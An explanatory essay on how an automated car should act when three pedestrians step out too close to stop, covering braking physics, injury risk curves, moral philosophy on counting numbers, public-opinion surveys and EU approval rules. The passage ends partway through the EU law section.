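# Defining a correct driving decision when several pedestrians step into the road at once

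## What choices does a car have when several people step out at once?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Pedestrians sometimes step into the road too close for any car to stop in time. When several do this within a second, a car driven by an ADS may be able to avoid only some of them, and its designers have to decide in advance what it should do. They need to consider vehicle dynamics and injury statistics before ethics or law, because tyres don't have enough grip for many of the manoeuvres people imagine.

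Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, describe an ADS as a set of layers. Perception turns sensor data into an account of the scene, including a prediction of where each vehicle and person will go next. The planner uses that prediction, the traffic rules and the car's position to produce a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Control turns the path into steering and brake commands. Engineers used to write planners by hand, as a search or an optimisation over possible paths. A learned planner instead relies on a model trained on data or simulated experience, which has no identifiable line of code for dealing with three pedestrians. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that deep learning is becoming the predominant approach.

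It helps to separate a requirement from the method used to meet it and the test used to check it. A requirement states what the car must do or avoid, precisely enough for someone to judge whether the car complied. "Never hit a person whom full braking would have spared" is a rough requirement. A hand-written braking rule and a trained neural network are two methods of meeting it. Older vehicle regulations, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out, often leave the requirement implicit in a test procedure with a few fixed conditions and a pass mark. A manufacturer could then tune a system to the standard dummies without making it any better at recognising real people in varied clothing. Several pedestrians at once make this problem worse, because no short list of test runs covers all the ways in which three people can stand and move.

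### How often one car meets several people

Crash statistics give only a rough idea of how often a car faces several pedestrians at once. *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in 6,993 crashes in the United States in 2024. At most 87 of those crashes, about 1.2%, therefore killed more than one pedestrian. The 2018 figures in NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2020) are similar, with 6,283 deaths in 6,189 crashes, so at most 94 crashes killed more than one.

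These figures count only deaths, so a crash that kills one person and breaks another's leg counts as a one-person crash, and a near miss involving three people is not counted at all. *My right to walk, my right to live*, a study from Benin, counted the injured as well as the dead and found 4,392 pedestrians in 3,760 crashes, or 1.17 per crash. Some of the gap between Benin and the United States must come from this difference in counting, but the published totals do not show how much. Crashes that kill several pedestrians are rare, at least in the United States, but it is unknown how often a car has several people in its path and hits only one of them, or none.

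Although these situations are rare, the designers of an automated driving system (ADS) still have to decide how it should respond. A human driver makes one hurried decision, but the designers have time to deliberate, and their decision applies to every car that runs the software.

### The three-pedestrian case

In this example, a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) along a straight two-way street. Two people, A and B, step from behind a parked van into the car's lane, 15 m ahead. At the same moment, a third person, C, steps from behind another parked vehicle into the opposite lane, 18 m ahead. The *Pedestrian Safety Guide and Countermeasure Selection System* classifies crashes like this as "dart/dash", in which an obstruction may hide the pedestrian from the driver until an instant before impact.

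The tyres can give the car a total acceleration of up to 6 m/s² in any direction, which means they can change its velocity by up to 6 m/s every second. The brakes take effect after 0.25 s, a delay that covers detection, computation and the build-up of brake pressure. The time to collision with A and B, meaning the time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction, is 1.08 s.

Suppose the car brakes as hard as it can in a straight line. During the delay it covers 13.9 × 0.25 = 3.5 m. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes *v*²/2*a*, here 13.9²/12 = 16.1 m. The car therefore needs about 19.5 m to stop but has only 15 m. After the delay, 11.5 m remain for braking, so the car hits A and B at √(13.9² − 2 × 6 × 11.5) = 7.4 m/s, or about 27 km/h, some 1.3 s after they appeared. Braking alone cannot achieve avoidance, which means preventing contact. It can achieve mitigation, which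 means reducing the harm from contact that can no longer be prevented. Here, braking removes about 72% of the car's kinetic energy before impact.

The impact speed is sensitive to the assumptions. It would be about 10 km/h with 8 m/s² of grip and about 32 km/h with 5 m/s². An extra tenth of a second of delay adds almost 4 km/h.

If the car steers round A and B, towards the opposite lane, it has less grip left for braking. The steering and braking forces act at right angles, so by Pythagoras the square of the braking deceleration plus the square of the sideways acceleration cannot exceed 6². A little steering therefore barely reduces the available braking, but a lot reduces it greatly. The speeds below show this effect, assuming that the car brakes as hard as the remaining grip allows.

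| Sideways shift on reaching A and B | Forward speed at that point |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 26.6 km/h |
| 0.5 m | 26.9 km/h |
| 1.0 m | 28.0 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 30.2 km/h |
| 2.0 m | 34.8 km/h |

If a 2 m shift clears both people, the car needs to accelerate sideways at 4.2 m/s², which leaves 4.3 m/s² for braking. When it draws level with A and B, it is moving sideways at about 4 m/s and has to use just as much grip in the other direction to straighten up. Braking therefore stays at 4.3 m/s², and the car reaches C, 3 m further on, at about 30 km/h.

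On these numbers, the choice is between hitting two people at 27 km/h and hitting one at 30 km/h. But the calculation makes the swerve look better than it is. It treats the car as a point, whereas a real car is 4 or 5 m long and would pass A and B at about 23° to the road, so it would sweep a strip wider than itself and might hit one of them with its side. Straightening up takes another 2 m of sideways travel, making 4 m in all, which is more than an ordinary 3.5 m lane. Steering lag is the most serious problem. Even with the best possible split between steering and braking, the car can move only about 2.2 m sideways before it reaches A and B. If the steering takes a tenth of a second longer than the brakes to act, that falls to 1.9 m and the car can no longer clear them. It would then hit at least one of them, faster than if it had simply braked, and still be heading for C.

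### What the impact does to a person

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) can be used to estimate how much a 3 km/h difference in impact speed changes the risk of injury. Monfort and Mueller took 202 American crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck someone aged 16 or over, and fitted curves of injury against impact speed. They weighted the crashes to match the national mix of injuries because crash databases over-represent severe crashes. The chance of at least a moderate injury, such as a concussion, reaches 50% at 35 km/h. The chance of a serious injury reaches 50% at 49 km/h, and the chance of death at 68 km/h. Road-safety researchers often call an impact speed safe if it carries a 10% risk of serious injury or less. Monfort and Mueller put that limit at 24 km/h, which is below both impact speeds in the three-pedestrian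 case.

The first two rows below apply their formulas to the speeds in the case, for a person of average age and a vehicle of average front height. The other two rows, for 20 and 35 mph, come from *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary of the same research by IIHS, the insurance-funded institute that carried it out.

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
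|---|---|---|---|
| 27 km/h (A and B, straight braking) | 35% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 30 km/h (C, swerve) | 41% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 32 km/h | 46% | 18% | 1% |
| 56 km/h | 86% | 67% | 19% |

Swerving is therefore somewhat worse per person, but it hits one person while braking hits two. How to add up risks to different people is a separate problem.

Risk also varies widely around these averages, depending on the person and the vehicle. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 75-year-old about a 28% chance of serious injury at 27 km/h, double the average. Vehicle height makes little difference at low speed but a large one at high speed. Between 24 and 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a person hit by a median-height car, and from 11% to 91% for a person hit by a median-height pickup. That probably explains why the American curves reach the same risk at speeds 20% to 40% lower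 than curves from Germany, where most of the vehicles in the sample were cars. The data include no children, which is a serious gap for a case about people running out from behind vans.

In the simulations in *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury*, turning angle and vehicle type mattered as well as speed, largely because they affected whether the pedestrian's head or trunk hit the ground first. A curve built from frontal impacts may therefore be inaccurate for a collision with a car that is still turning.

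### What the sensors cannot show

The example so far has A, B and C standing still, but real people move. In the 1.3 s before the braking car arrives, someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 2 m, and someone running at 3 m/s covers about 4 m, enough to cross the lane. By the time the car arrives, A may have crossed its path, may be standing in the middle of it, or may have jumped back behind the van. Cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply positions and speeds only up to the present, and a few tenths of a second of these data are consistent with all three outcomes.

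C matters even if the car brakes in a straight line. If A and B get clear, the car passes the 18 m mark at about 16 km/h before it stops, and by then C may have walked across the centre line into its path. Uncertainty about C can also favour swerving, because C may step back and leave the opposite lane empty.

With three people and three possible reactions each, there are 27 combinations. Multiplying each person's separate chances gives the probability of a combination only if people move independently, and people who are walking together usually don't. Suppose A and B are a parent and child holding hands, and each has an even chance of jumping back. If they decide separately, the chance that both are out of the way is one in four, and the chance that one jumps while the other stays is one in two. If they move as a pair, the chance that both are out of the way is one in two, and they never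 split up. A prediction system could therefore estimate each person's chances correctly and still be badly wrong about how likely each combination is.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore say that predicting what interacting people will do requires reasoning about them jointly, including how the car's own movements will change theirs. They consider complex machine-learning methods the most promising way to do this. Accounting for the car's effect on people is the harder part in an emergency, because a car that swerves towards C is likely to change what C does.

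### The argument for braking in a straight line

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall (2019) uses these facts about tyres and people to give a general answer. She contends that the car's two options are not alike, because one is a controlled stop and the other is a gamble. She therefore rejects the comparison, made in the literature, between self-driving cars and the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one.

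Davnall's reasoning starts with friction. A rolling tyre grips the road by static friction, because the rubber touching the tarmac is momentarily at rest, and this grip is stronger than the kinetic friction of a sliding tyre. Static friction has a maximum, which braking and steering share. A driver who swerves hard enough to miss something inside the stopping distance either gives up braking, and so hits whatever comes next at a higher speed, or exceeds that maximum and skids. A skidding car is hard for other people to predict, and it may spin and strike someone with its side instead of with a front end designed to lift a pedestrian onto the bonnet. A side impact is also more dangerous for the people inside. In British figures that Davnall cites, a driver's risk of death at 30 mph is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact to the driver's own side.

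Davnall therefore argues that swerving could be right only if hitting the people on one side were far worse than hitting those on the other, and the car could detect this. She doubts that it could. Sensors at car height cannot detect who stands behind the front row of a group, or reliably identify who is frail. People also react to the car. In her example, a class of schoolchildren runs into the road, the car swerves towards the pavement, and the children leap back into its path. Braking in a straight line is at least what they expect. Davnall concludes that in any unavoidable collision involving no other vehicle, the car should brake in a straight line, and that further information about who is in the way is irrelevant.

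The three-pedestrian case supports much of this argument. The swerve fails if the steering is a tenth of a second late, and no designer should rely on that margin to protect three people. Other parts of the argument are weaker. The point about hidden people applies in both directions, since a child could as easily be standing behind A and B as behind C. Davnall also describes the braking and steering forces as simply adding together, which overstates how much gentle steering reduces braking. If the car shifts half a metre, it sheds 0.3 km/h less speed, and if B has only just stepped past the edge of the van, that shift might be enough to miss B altogether. The physics rules out a sharp swerve but leaves a good deal of room for small corrections within the lane, which a planner that may only brake could not make.

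Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, take the opposite view. Their "ethical steering control system" predicts the injuries on each available path and always steers onto the path with the lowest total. In their main scenario, a car with two occupants must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians, and it brakes in both cases. The predictions come from a simplified model with a constant steering angle, ideal actuators and no detailed treatment of friction. In the worked example, the car starts at 20 m/s, steers at 0.15 radians (just under 9°) and brakes at 5 m/s². Steering at that angle and speed would take a sideways acceleration of about 24 m/s², which is four times the grip in the three-pedestrian case, more than twice the acceleration of gravity, and more than any road car's tyres could supply.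 The model assumes the car can swerve this hard and still brake fully, which is the assumption Davnall attacks. A system of this kind might still work with a realistic tyre model, but it would find far fewer swerves worth making.

Davnall limits her conclusion to cases with one vehicle. That still covers many cases, since 90% of American pedestrian deaths in 2024 occurred in single-vehicle crashes on NHTSA's count, though the count leaves out any oncoming car that a swerve would have met. If a lorry is coming head-on, she allows that mounting a low kerb may be safer than staying put. Traffic behind is the more common worry. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, sorted 970 Californian crash reports involving autonomous vehicles and found that the largest class, 27.4%, was rear-end crashes with a stopped autonomous vehicle. Davnall argues that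 such crashes tend to be mild, because both vehicles start at about the same speed, and that the fault lies with the driver who followed too closely. She concedes that whiplash can be severe and that a hard stop will sometimes do more harm than a gentler one. A shunt from behind is plainly the lesser danger when A and B are in the road, but it may not be when the obstacle is a loose tarpaulin, which is her example.

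### The seconds before

The analysis above assumes that the car is travelling at 50 km/h when A and B appear. At 40 km/h, it would cover 2.8 m during the delay and 10.3 m under braking, stopping after about 13 m, 2 m short of A and B. It would hit nobody, so there would be no need to choose whom to steer towards. Braking in a straight line avoids everyone in the case at any speed below 12 m/s (43 km/h), provided that C stays out of the car's lane.

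The van was visible well before the people were. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h over the 100 m before it would have added less than two seconds to the trip. If a requirement covers only the emergency, a car could meet it in full by driving past the van at 50 km/h and then braking perfectly, even though it still hit two people. A useful requirement must also cover the speed at which the car approaches places where someone could be hidden. Davnall similarly suggests that on bends and in narrow lanes the car should slow down in advance, so that an emergency stop cannot carry it out of its lane.

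Driving more slowly reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because people can step out at any distance. If A and B appear at 10 m instead of 15 m, the car still hits them at about 22 km/h if it had slowed to 40 km/h, and at about 39 km/h if it had stayed at 50 km/h.

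## Why is no single action obviously correct?

Slowing down near parked vans makes emergencies rarer, but some people will still step out too close for the car to miss everyone. People disagree about what the car should do then, and they often misunderstand one another because their doubts are about different things. Some doubts are about facts or values, while others arise because two rules conflict or because people judge a decision by its outcome.

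### Four sources of doubt

When A and B appear, nobody knows whether they will freeze, run on or jump back. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash only if the bus swings back, which is unlikely. Otherwise the vehicles collide at their corners, which is more dangerous than a full frontal collision. To choose, the planner has to estimate the possible outcomes of each path, how likely they are, and how reliable the sensor data behind those estimates is. Better sensors and predictions reduce this kind of uncertainty.

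People would disagree about values even if the car had perfect sensors. Two people can watch the same recording of a crash, agree on every speed and distance, and still disagree about whether hitting pedestrians A and B is worse than hitting pedestrian C. Goodall considers predicting the outcomes the hardest technical part of the problem and deciding how bad each outcome is the hardest moral part.

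Even when people share values, their rules can conflict. A car instructed to stay in its lane and avoid pedestrians cannot always do both. A single rule can also fail if a machine applies it literally. Goodall adapts Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Taken literally, the law would prohibit sudden braking, which can give the occupants whiplash, and a car that obeyed it might never drive at all. Engineers can add exceptions, but Goodall doubts that they could ever finish, because cars keep encountering new situations.

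Hindsight can also change which action looks correct. Suppose the car brakes and injures A and B, and a video later shows C stepping back and leaving the opposite lane empty. A swerve might have hurt nobody, but the planner could not have had that information when it chose to brake. *Save the Five*, a philosophy paper about rescue dilemmas, distinguishes what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given their evidence. Its example is a doctor who starts chemotherapy without any evidence that the patient has cancer. If the patient turns out to have cancer, the treatment was right, but the doctor still acted wrongly.

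A requirement for an ADS has to use the evidence standard, since a planner cannot act on facts it lacks. But the evidence should include whatever the car could reasonably have gathered, for example by passing the van more slowly. Otherwise, a manufacturer could excuse bad decisions by fitting bad sensors.

### Two choices that divide the principles

In the three-pedestrian case, a full swerve fails if the steering is slightly late, so most moral principles lead to the same answer as Davnall's argument from physics, which is to brake and stay in lane. The principles give different answers on two other choices.

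The first is an ideal swerve, which would certainly clear A and B but would hit C at a slightly higher speed. No real car could do this reliably at 15 m, but most of the philosophical literature assumes this kind of choice. The second is a half-metre shift within the lane, for which the tyres have ample grip. Suppose B has only just stepped past the edge of the van. The shift then misses B, but the car hits A very slightly faster than it would have in a straight line.

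### Harming the fewest people

The simplest principle is to harm as few people as possible. It assumes that an injury matters equally whoever suffers it, that injuries to different people can be added up, and that the right action is the one with the smallest total. The ideal swerve hits one person instead of two at nearly the same speed, so on this principle the car should swerve. It should also make the half-metre shift, because that spares B with almost no added harm to A.

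Harming the fewest people does not always minimise harm, because injuries differ in severity. Two sprained ankles are less harmful than one death. Anyone who wants to minimise harm therefore has to give injuries numerical weights, which raises further problems.

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argues against adding up harms. If he could save either five strangers or one, he would toss a coin, and he would do the same if the larger group were fifty. Each person stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. When people say that five deaths are worse than one, he asks whom they are worse for. He also points out that a person may save a friend instead of five strangers, which he thinks makes it hard to defend a general duty to save the larger group. A coin toss gives everyone the same chance of being saved, which he considers the best expression of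 equal concern for them.

In the ideal swerve, this means tossing a coin to decide whether to save A and B or to save C. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, notes that Taurek describes what he would do and never claims that everyone must toss a coin. On that reading, the car would be permitted to go either way. *Save the Five* also mentions a lottery in which the rescuer draws one person at random and saves that person's group. A and B would then have a two-in-three chance of being saved. Software can easily draw lots, but an investigator could not tell from a single crash whether the draw was fair, so the car would have to record it.

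On Muñoz's reading, Taurek still thinks a rescuer must save an extra person if they can do so without making anyone worse off. If the half-metre shift spared B and made no difference to A or C, even Taurek would require it.

### Replies to Taurek

Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that numbers matter because people matter equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz tests this by comparing moral principles with voting rules. Every voter has one vote under majority rule and a veto under unanimity rule. Under either rule, the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences, so neither treats anyone as special. Counting the numbers resembles majority rule, and Taurek's view resembles unanimity rule, because C's interest alone is enough to block a duty to save A and B. Muñoz concludes that both views treat people as equals, and that equality cannot settle which is right.

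Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon put forward a more careful argument. Suppose that only A and C are in the road. Their claims balance, so the choice is a tie. Now B steps out beside A. If the car still treats the choice as a tie, it behaves as if B were not there, and B seems not to count. B's claim should therefore break the tie. Muñoz replies that this argument needs an extra premise, that each person's claim must be able to break a tie. He adds that fair voting rules can lack this property. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes to win, one extra supporter often changes nothing, yet every voter has the same power. He is right that the argument needs the premise, but the premise is still attractive when the extra person is B, who could be run over.

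*Don't Count on Taurek* raises a different objection, that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. For example, a rescuer who plans to save A and B may, on Taurek's view, switch to saving C, and then switch from C to A alone, since those two claims also balance. The rescuer has then made two permitted switches but abandoned B for nothing, which Taurek forbids. He could reply that a rescuer has to consider all the available plans together, but he would then have to explain why the switches are wrong when made in sequence.

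Other critics use more extreme numbers, such as Sanders, who sets one person against ten billion, where Taurek's reasoning still leads to a coin toss. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes the middle position that numbers count, but that giving everyone an equal chance can sometimes matter more than saving more people, as when one group has 1,000,000 members and the other has 1,000,001. It is not obvious how this applies to A, B and C, because the groups again differ by one person, but one is twice the size of the other. The answer depends on whether absolute or relative differences matter.

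The argument in *Save the Five* comes closest to the situation of a car's designers, because its rescuer does not know who is where. Six people are about to go to two islands, five to the larger and one to the smaller. A die has already picked the one, but nobody has seen the result, and the rescuer has to send the ship now. The argument starts with one of the six, Alex, whose number is 1. One button saves Alex only if the die landed on 1, and another saves Alex only if it landed on any other number. The rescuer should plainly press the second, which gives Alex a five in six chance of being saved. The rescuer then faces the same choice for each of the six people, using that person's number. Pressing the better button for everyone has the same effect as sending the ship to the larger island. Any other combination gives somebody a one in six chance when they could have had five in six without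 reducing anyone else's chances.

A follower of Taurek can accept this and say that ordinary rescues are different, because the rescuer knows who is in which group. *Save the Five* challenges this reply with a case in which the rescuer learns that the person on the smaller island comes second in an alphabetical list of the six. It is hard to believe that this cancels a duty to save the other five, and names and photographs seem no better. Detailed knowledge of the people's lives might matter, but then Taurek's view would no longer apply to strangers. An ADS has data only on the positions, outlines and movements of A, B and C. If this argument is sound, the numbers should count in its decision, though they may not count enough to justify steering at C.

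### Protecting whoever faces the greatest risk

On a third principle, the car should protect whoever is in the greatest danger, without adding up harms or tossing a coin. The premises are that only individuals can complain about a decision, that the person facing the gravest risk has the strongest complaint, and that the right action makes the strongest complaint as weak as possible. In the ideal swerve, C would be hit slightly faster than A or B would be under braking, so on this principle the car should brake and hit both A and B. The answer would be the same if there were ten people in the lane.

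This principle is clearly appealing when one person faces death and several others face bruises, but it works badly when the risks are close. The gap between the two impact speeds is smaller than the effect of a tenth of a second's delay in braking, so a small error in the car's estimates could reverse the answer. A strict version would also prohibit the half-metre shift because it slightly increases the danger to A, who will be hit anyway, even though it spares B completely. Few people would accept that result. A more sensible version treats nearly equal risks as equal and then counts how many people face them, but somebody has to decide how close the risks must be for this to apply.

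The result also changes if people compare complaints after the event instead of risks before it. Suppose A and B have frozen, so braking is certain to hit them, while C may step back. Only swerving might leave nobody with a complaint. *Save the Five* reports that some philosophers would reason this way in the die example, giving one person poor odds so that all six might survive. The paper rejects this reasoning because the rescuer could have given that person much better odds without affecting anyone else. That objection does not apply directly to the car, since protecting C would leave A and B worse off.

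### Steering danger towards someone who was safe

Someone could agree that two injuries are worse than one and still object to the swerve, because it aims the car at a person it was not going to hit. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) compares the usual trolley problem, in which a bystander pulls a switch to divert the tram, with a version in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy person off a footbridge onto the track. Many people would pull the switch but would not push, although both acts kill one person and save five. For Kamm, the trolley problem is the general question of why people may kill a few to save more by some methods but not by others. It includes cases without trams, such as a doctor who could save five patients by killing a healthy one for organs.

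The argument against swerving is that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to protect someone. The car is already heading for A and B but not for C, so swerving would harm C, whereas braking would only fail to protect A and B. On this view, the car should brake.

The argument is weakest at the word "merely". Unlike a bystander at a switch, the car is itself the danger, and its designers chose how fast it would pass the van. It is more like the tram's driver, who will run somebody over on either track. Someone who still opposes the swerve has to rely on C's claim not to be drawn into a danger that was heading elsewhere. That claim depends on what "heading" means. On a bend, a car that stops steering leaves its lane, so "heading" most naturally means the path along the car's lane rather than the direction it is pointing.

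C's position matters a great deal on this view. If C stays in the opposite lane, the car's normal path never reaches C, and only a swerve creates the danger. If C walks on across the centre line, C is already in the car's path and the objection is much weaker. It is also unclear whether C counts as a bystander, because C has stepped into a live traffic lane. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) quotes a German ethics commission's rule that those who generate the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. If walking in the road counts as generating risk, C is involved, and so are A and B. If only the people in the car generate the risk, all three pedestrians are uninvolved, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

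Someone who simply counts injuries would use C's position only to predict who will be hit, because an injury is equally bad in either lane. Taurek wouldn't treat C's position as morally important either, since C has as much to lose as A wherever C stands.

A complete ban on redirecting danger would be unworkable because nearly every steering movement makes somebody slightly less safe. Even the half-metre shift brings the car a little closer to C. The principle therefore needs a threshold, such as forbidding the car from entering the opposite lane when someone is standing there.

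### Favouring those with right of way

Traffic rules let strangers rely on one another. On one view, people who break them accept some of the resulting danger, so when a car cannot avoid everyone, the harm should fall on those who broke the rules. If C were on a marked crossing and A and B were not, the car should protect C by braking in its lane. If A and B were on the crossing and C was not, it should make the ideal swerve. In this case, all three step out from behind parked vehicles and nobody is on a crossing, so the principle does not determine what the car should do.

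Using right of way to decide whom to hit has other problems even when it gives an answer. Stepping out carelessly is a small fault, and a serious injury is far out of proportion to it. Children often don't understand the rules, and a badly parked van may leave a careful adult with no good place to cross. A car also cannot easily tell from its sensors who is to blame. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticisms Nyholm reports, objects more generally to machines that would in effect punish some people and condemn them to death. Right of way is more useful for predicting what pedestrians will do than for choosing whom to hit. People on a crossing are likely to keep walking because they trust drivers to stop, and the planner should allow for that.

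### What the public prefers

Since the principles disagree, one option is to ask the public. Awad and colleagues did this with the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and collected 39.6 million decisions in ten languages from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session contained 13 scenarios. In each scenario, respondents chose whether an automated car stayed on course or swerved, and either choice killed a group of one to five characters.

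The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of characters, their age, sex and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. Awad and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed the chance that respondents would spare a group, averaged over the other features. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones, but had only a weak preference about whether the car should stay on course. Nearly half a million respondents also gave details such as age, sex, income and politics, and none of these reversed any preference.

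Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues grouped 130 of them into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a "Southern" one made up largely of Latin American countries. People in more individualistic cultures were more inclined to spare the larger group. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

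Most Moral Machine respondents would probably choose the ideal swerve, since they cared a lot about saving more people and little about staying on course. But in the survey's scenarios, whoever the car hits is certain to die, and the car knows for certain who everyone is. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. In the three-pedestrian case, every outcome is uncertain, and a death is unlikely at either impact speed.

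The format also left no way to ask for equal treatment. Someone who thought age should make no difference still had to pick a group, and could express indifference only through a pattern of choices across many scenarios. In a 2020 reply in *Nature*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of having the car treat people equally, and most respondents chose it over favouring people by characteristics such as age or sex. A large preference for the young in a forced choice is therefore weak evidence that people want cars to take age into account.

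Krügel's survey used scenarios with risks instead of certain deaths. Respondents did not simply want the car to minimise the chance of a collision, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This willingness is more encouraging than the results of earlier work by members of the Moral Machine team, which Nyholm summarises. In that work, people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect its occupants.

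### Why a majority does not settle the requirement

Awad and colleagues state that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. Their respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the population of any country. Even if the sample were perfect, a majority preference would not establish what a car ought to do. For example, respondents from more unequal countries were more inclined to favour characters of high social status. If majority preference were enough, those countries would have a reason to build cars that spare executives before homeless people.

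A majority can also vote for a rule that harms somebody else. According to Nyholm, Harris objects to the method because he thinks a society should settle matters of life and death through slow moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoon-like pictures.

The case for listening to the public is mainly practical. Even if automated cars become much safer than human drivers, they will save lives only if people are willing to use them and share the road with them. Awad and colleagues argue that a solution every ethicist accepted would be useless if the public rejected it. That is a good reason to find out what people won't tolerate and to explain unpopular decisions carefully. Public opinion therefore affects which rules can succeed, but a popular rule may still be unfair to the person the car hits.

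### Whether trolley problems mislead

Some critics think the trolley problem is the wrong starting point. Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), fears that it will marginalise the ethics of automated driving if the public comes to see it as the field's only question. He also objects that it assumes certainty about the outcomes and surroundings, and offers two options when a real car has many. In a related argument, Nyholm and Jilles Smids wrote in 2016 that a person at a switch decides alone and on the spot, whereas many people decide in advance, under uncertainty, how a car will behave, and may be legally responsible for the result.

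The half-metre shift supports the complaint about limited options. A thought experiment with only "brake" and "swerve" leaves out the shift, although in the three-pedestrian case it may be the most useful thing the car can do beyond braking. Leaving out the car's approach to the van is worse, because driving at 40 km/h would have removed the dilemma.

In an article for general readers, Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction and argues that ordinary ones raise the hard questions. How a car behaves at a crosswalk affects everyone in a city, so the city has to find an answer that balances competing interests. It cannot get that answer from one person's intuition about a tram, however firm.

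Nyholm nevertheless defends comparing trolley cases with real crashes. Where they are similar, the trolley case raises a question that designers have to answer. Where they differ, working out the difference helps to show what matters in the real crash. This modest defence seems right. The ideal swerve is physically unrealistic, but it separates the view that C's injury counts the same in either lane from the view that C has a special claim to be left alone. It cannot show how likely a real swerve is to succeed, which decides most real cases.

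### The same choice many times over

The objection about certainty is weaker when applied to a policy instead of a single crash. Even if no encounter ever offers two certain outcomes, a car's software distributes risk over many encounters in a way that favours some people over others. If every car brakes in its own lane, the risk falls mostly on the people in that lane. If every car steers towards the smallest group, some of the risk moves to people who walk alone. Cars that chose between two groups at random would treat them equally in each encounter but would injure more people in the long run.

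Ordinary driving settings also distribute risk. A car that gives parked vans a wide berth protects people who might step out from behind them, but it moves closer to oncoming cyclists. Driving more slowly protects pedestrians but makes passengers' trips longer. Kamm imagined a stark version of this trade-off in 1996. As Nyholm recounts it, someone has to program a self-driving ambulance either always to put speed first, even if that means running into pedestrians, or never to do so. The programmer cannot know which patients or pedestrians the choice will affect, but it still exposes one group to danger for the benefit of the other.

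Taurek treated policies differently from single rescues. In a passage that *Save the Five* quotes, he considers people who have equal claims on a shared resource, such as a rescue ship. They could all agree in advance that the captain should save the larger group, because none of them knows which group they will be in and the policy gives each of them the best chance of being saved. Taurek doesn't object to this, since nobody has to claim that five deaths are worse than one. The same reasoning applies to automated cars. Someone who is equally likely to be A, B or C has a two-in-three chance of being in the pair, so they do better under a policy that spares the pair.

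This argument has two difficulties. First, people are not equally likely to be in each position. Someone who usually walks alone will more often be in C's place, and would do better if a coin toss decided. Second, pedestrians have no share in the car, unlike the joint owners of Taurek's ship, and nobody has asked them to agree to anything.

The other difficulty is that the argument can justify policies almost nobody would accept, such as a hospital killing one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. That policy might also improve everyone's chances of survival in advance. Anyone who uses the argument to justify steering towards C therefore has to explain why C's case is different. They might argue that everyone on the road already accepts some danger from traffic, or that the car will hit somebody whatever it does, whereas the surgeon can leave the healthy patient alone.

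## What do laws and vehicle regulations require?

Regulators have to decide which cars may use public roads, even though philosophers still disagree about whether a car may steer towards C. Most regulators have avoided that question. They tell manufacturers to prevent collisions and to limit the harm when prevention fails, and they leave each manufacturer to show how its cars do this. The European Union has also set numerical limits for pedestrians who step into the road, so we can work out what EU law would require in the three-pedestrian case.

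### When EU law requires the car to avoid a pedestrian

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what an automated driving system (ADS) must do to gain approval. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, as well as automated valet parking. Since 2022, EU law has let manufacturers register up to 1,500 such vehicles of each type per year.

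*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, and the consolidated version dates from 24 March. The amendment leaves the 2022 pedestrian limits unchanged. In Annex III, which contains the pedestrian scenarios, it replaces only a diagram about turning and a paragraph about safety management across a manufacturer's suppliers.

Point 1.4.2 of that annex concerns people who move into the car's lane, including pedestrians who start to cross. The car has to avoid them if the time to collision, when they enter the lane, is at least

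*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where *v* is the car's speed, β is its maximum deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ is the time it takes to start emergency braking (0.1 s) and τ is the time the brakes then take to reach full force (0.3 s).

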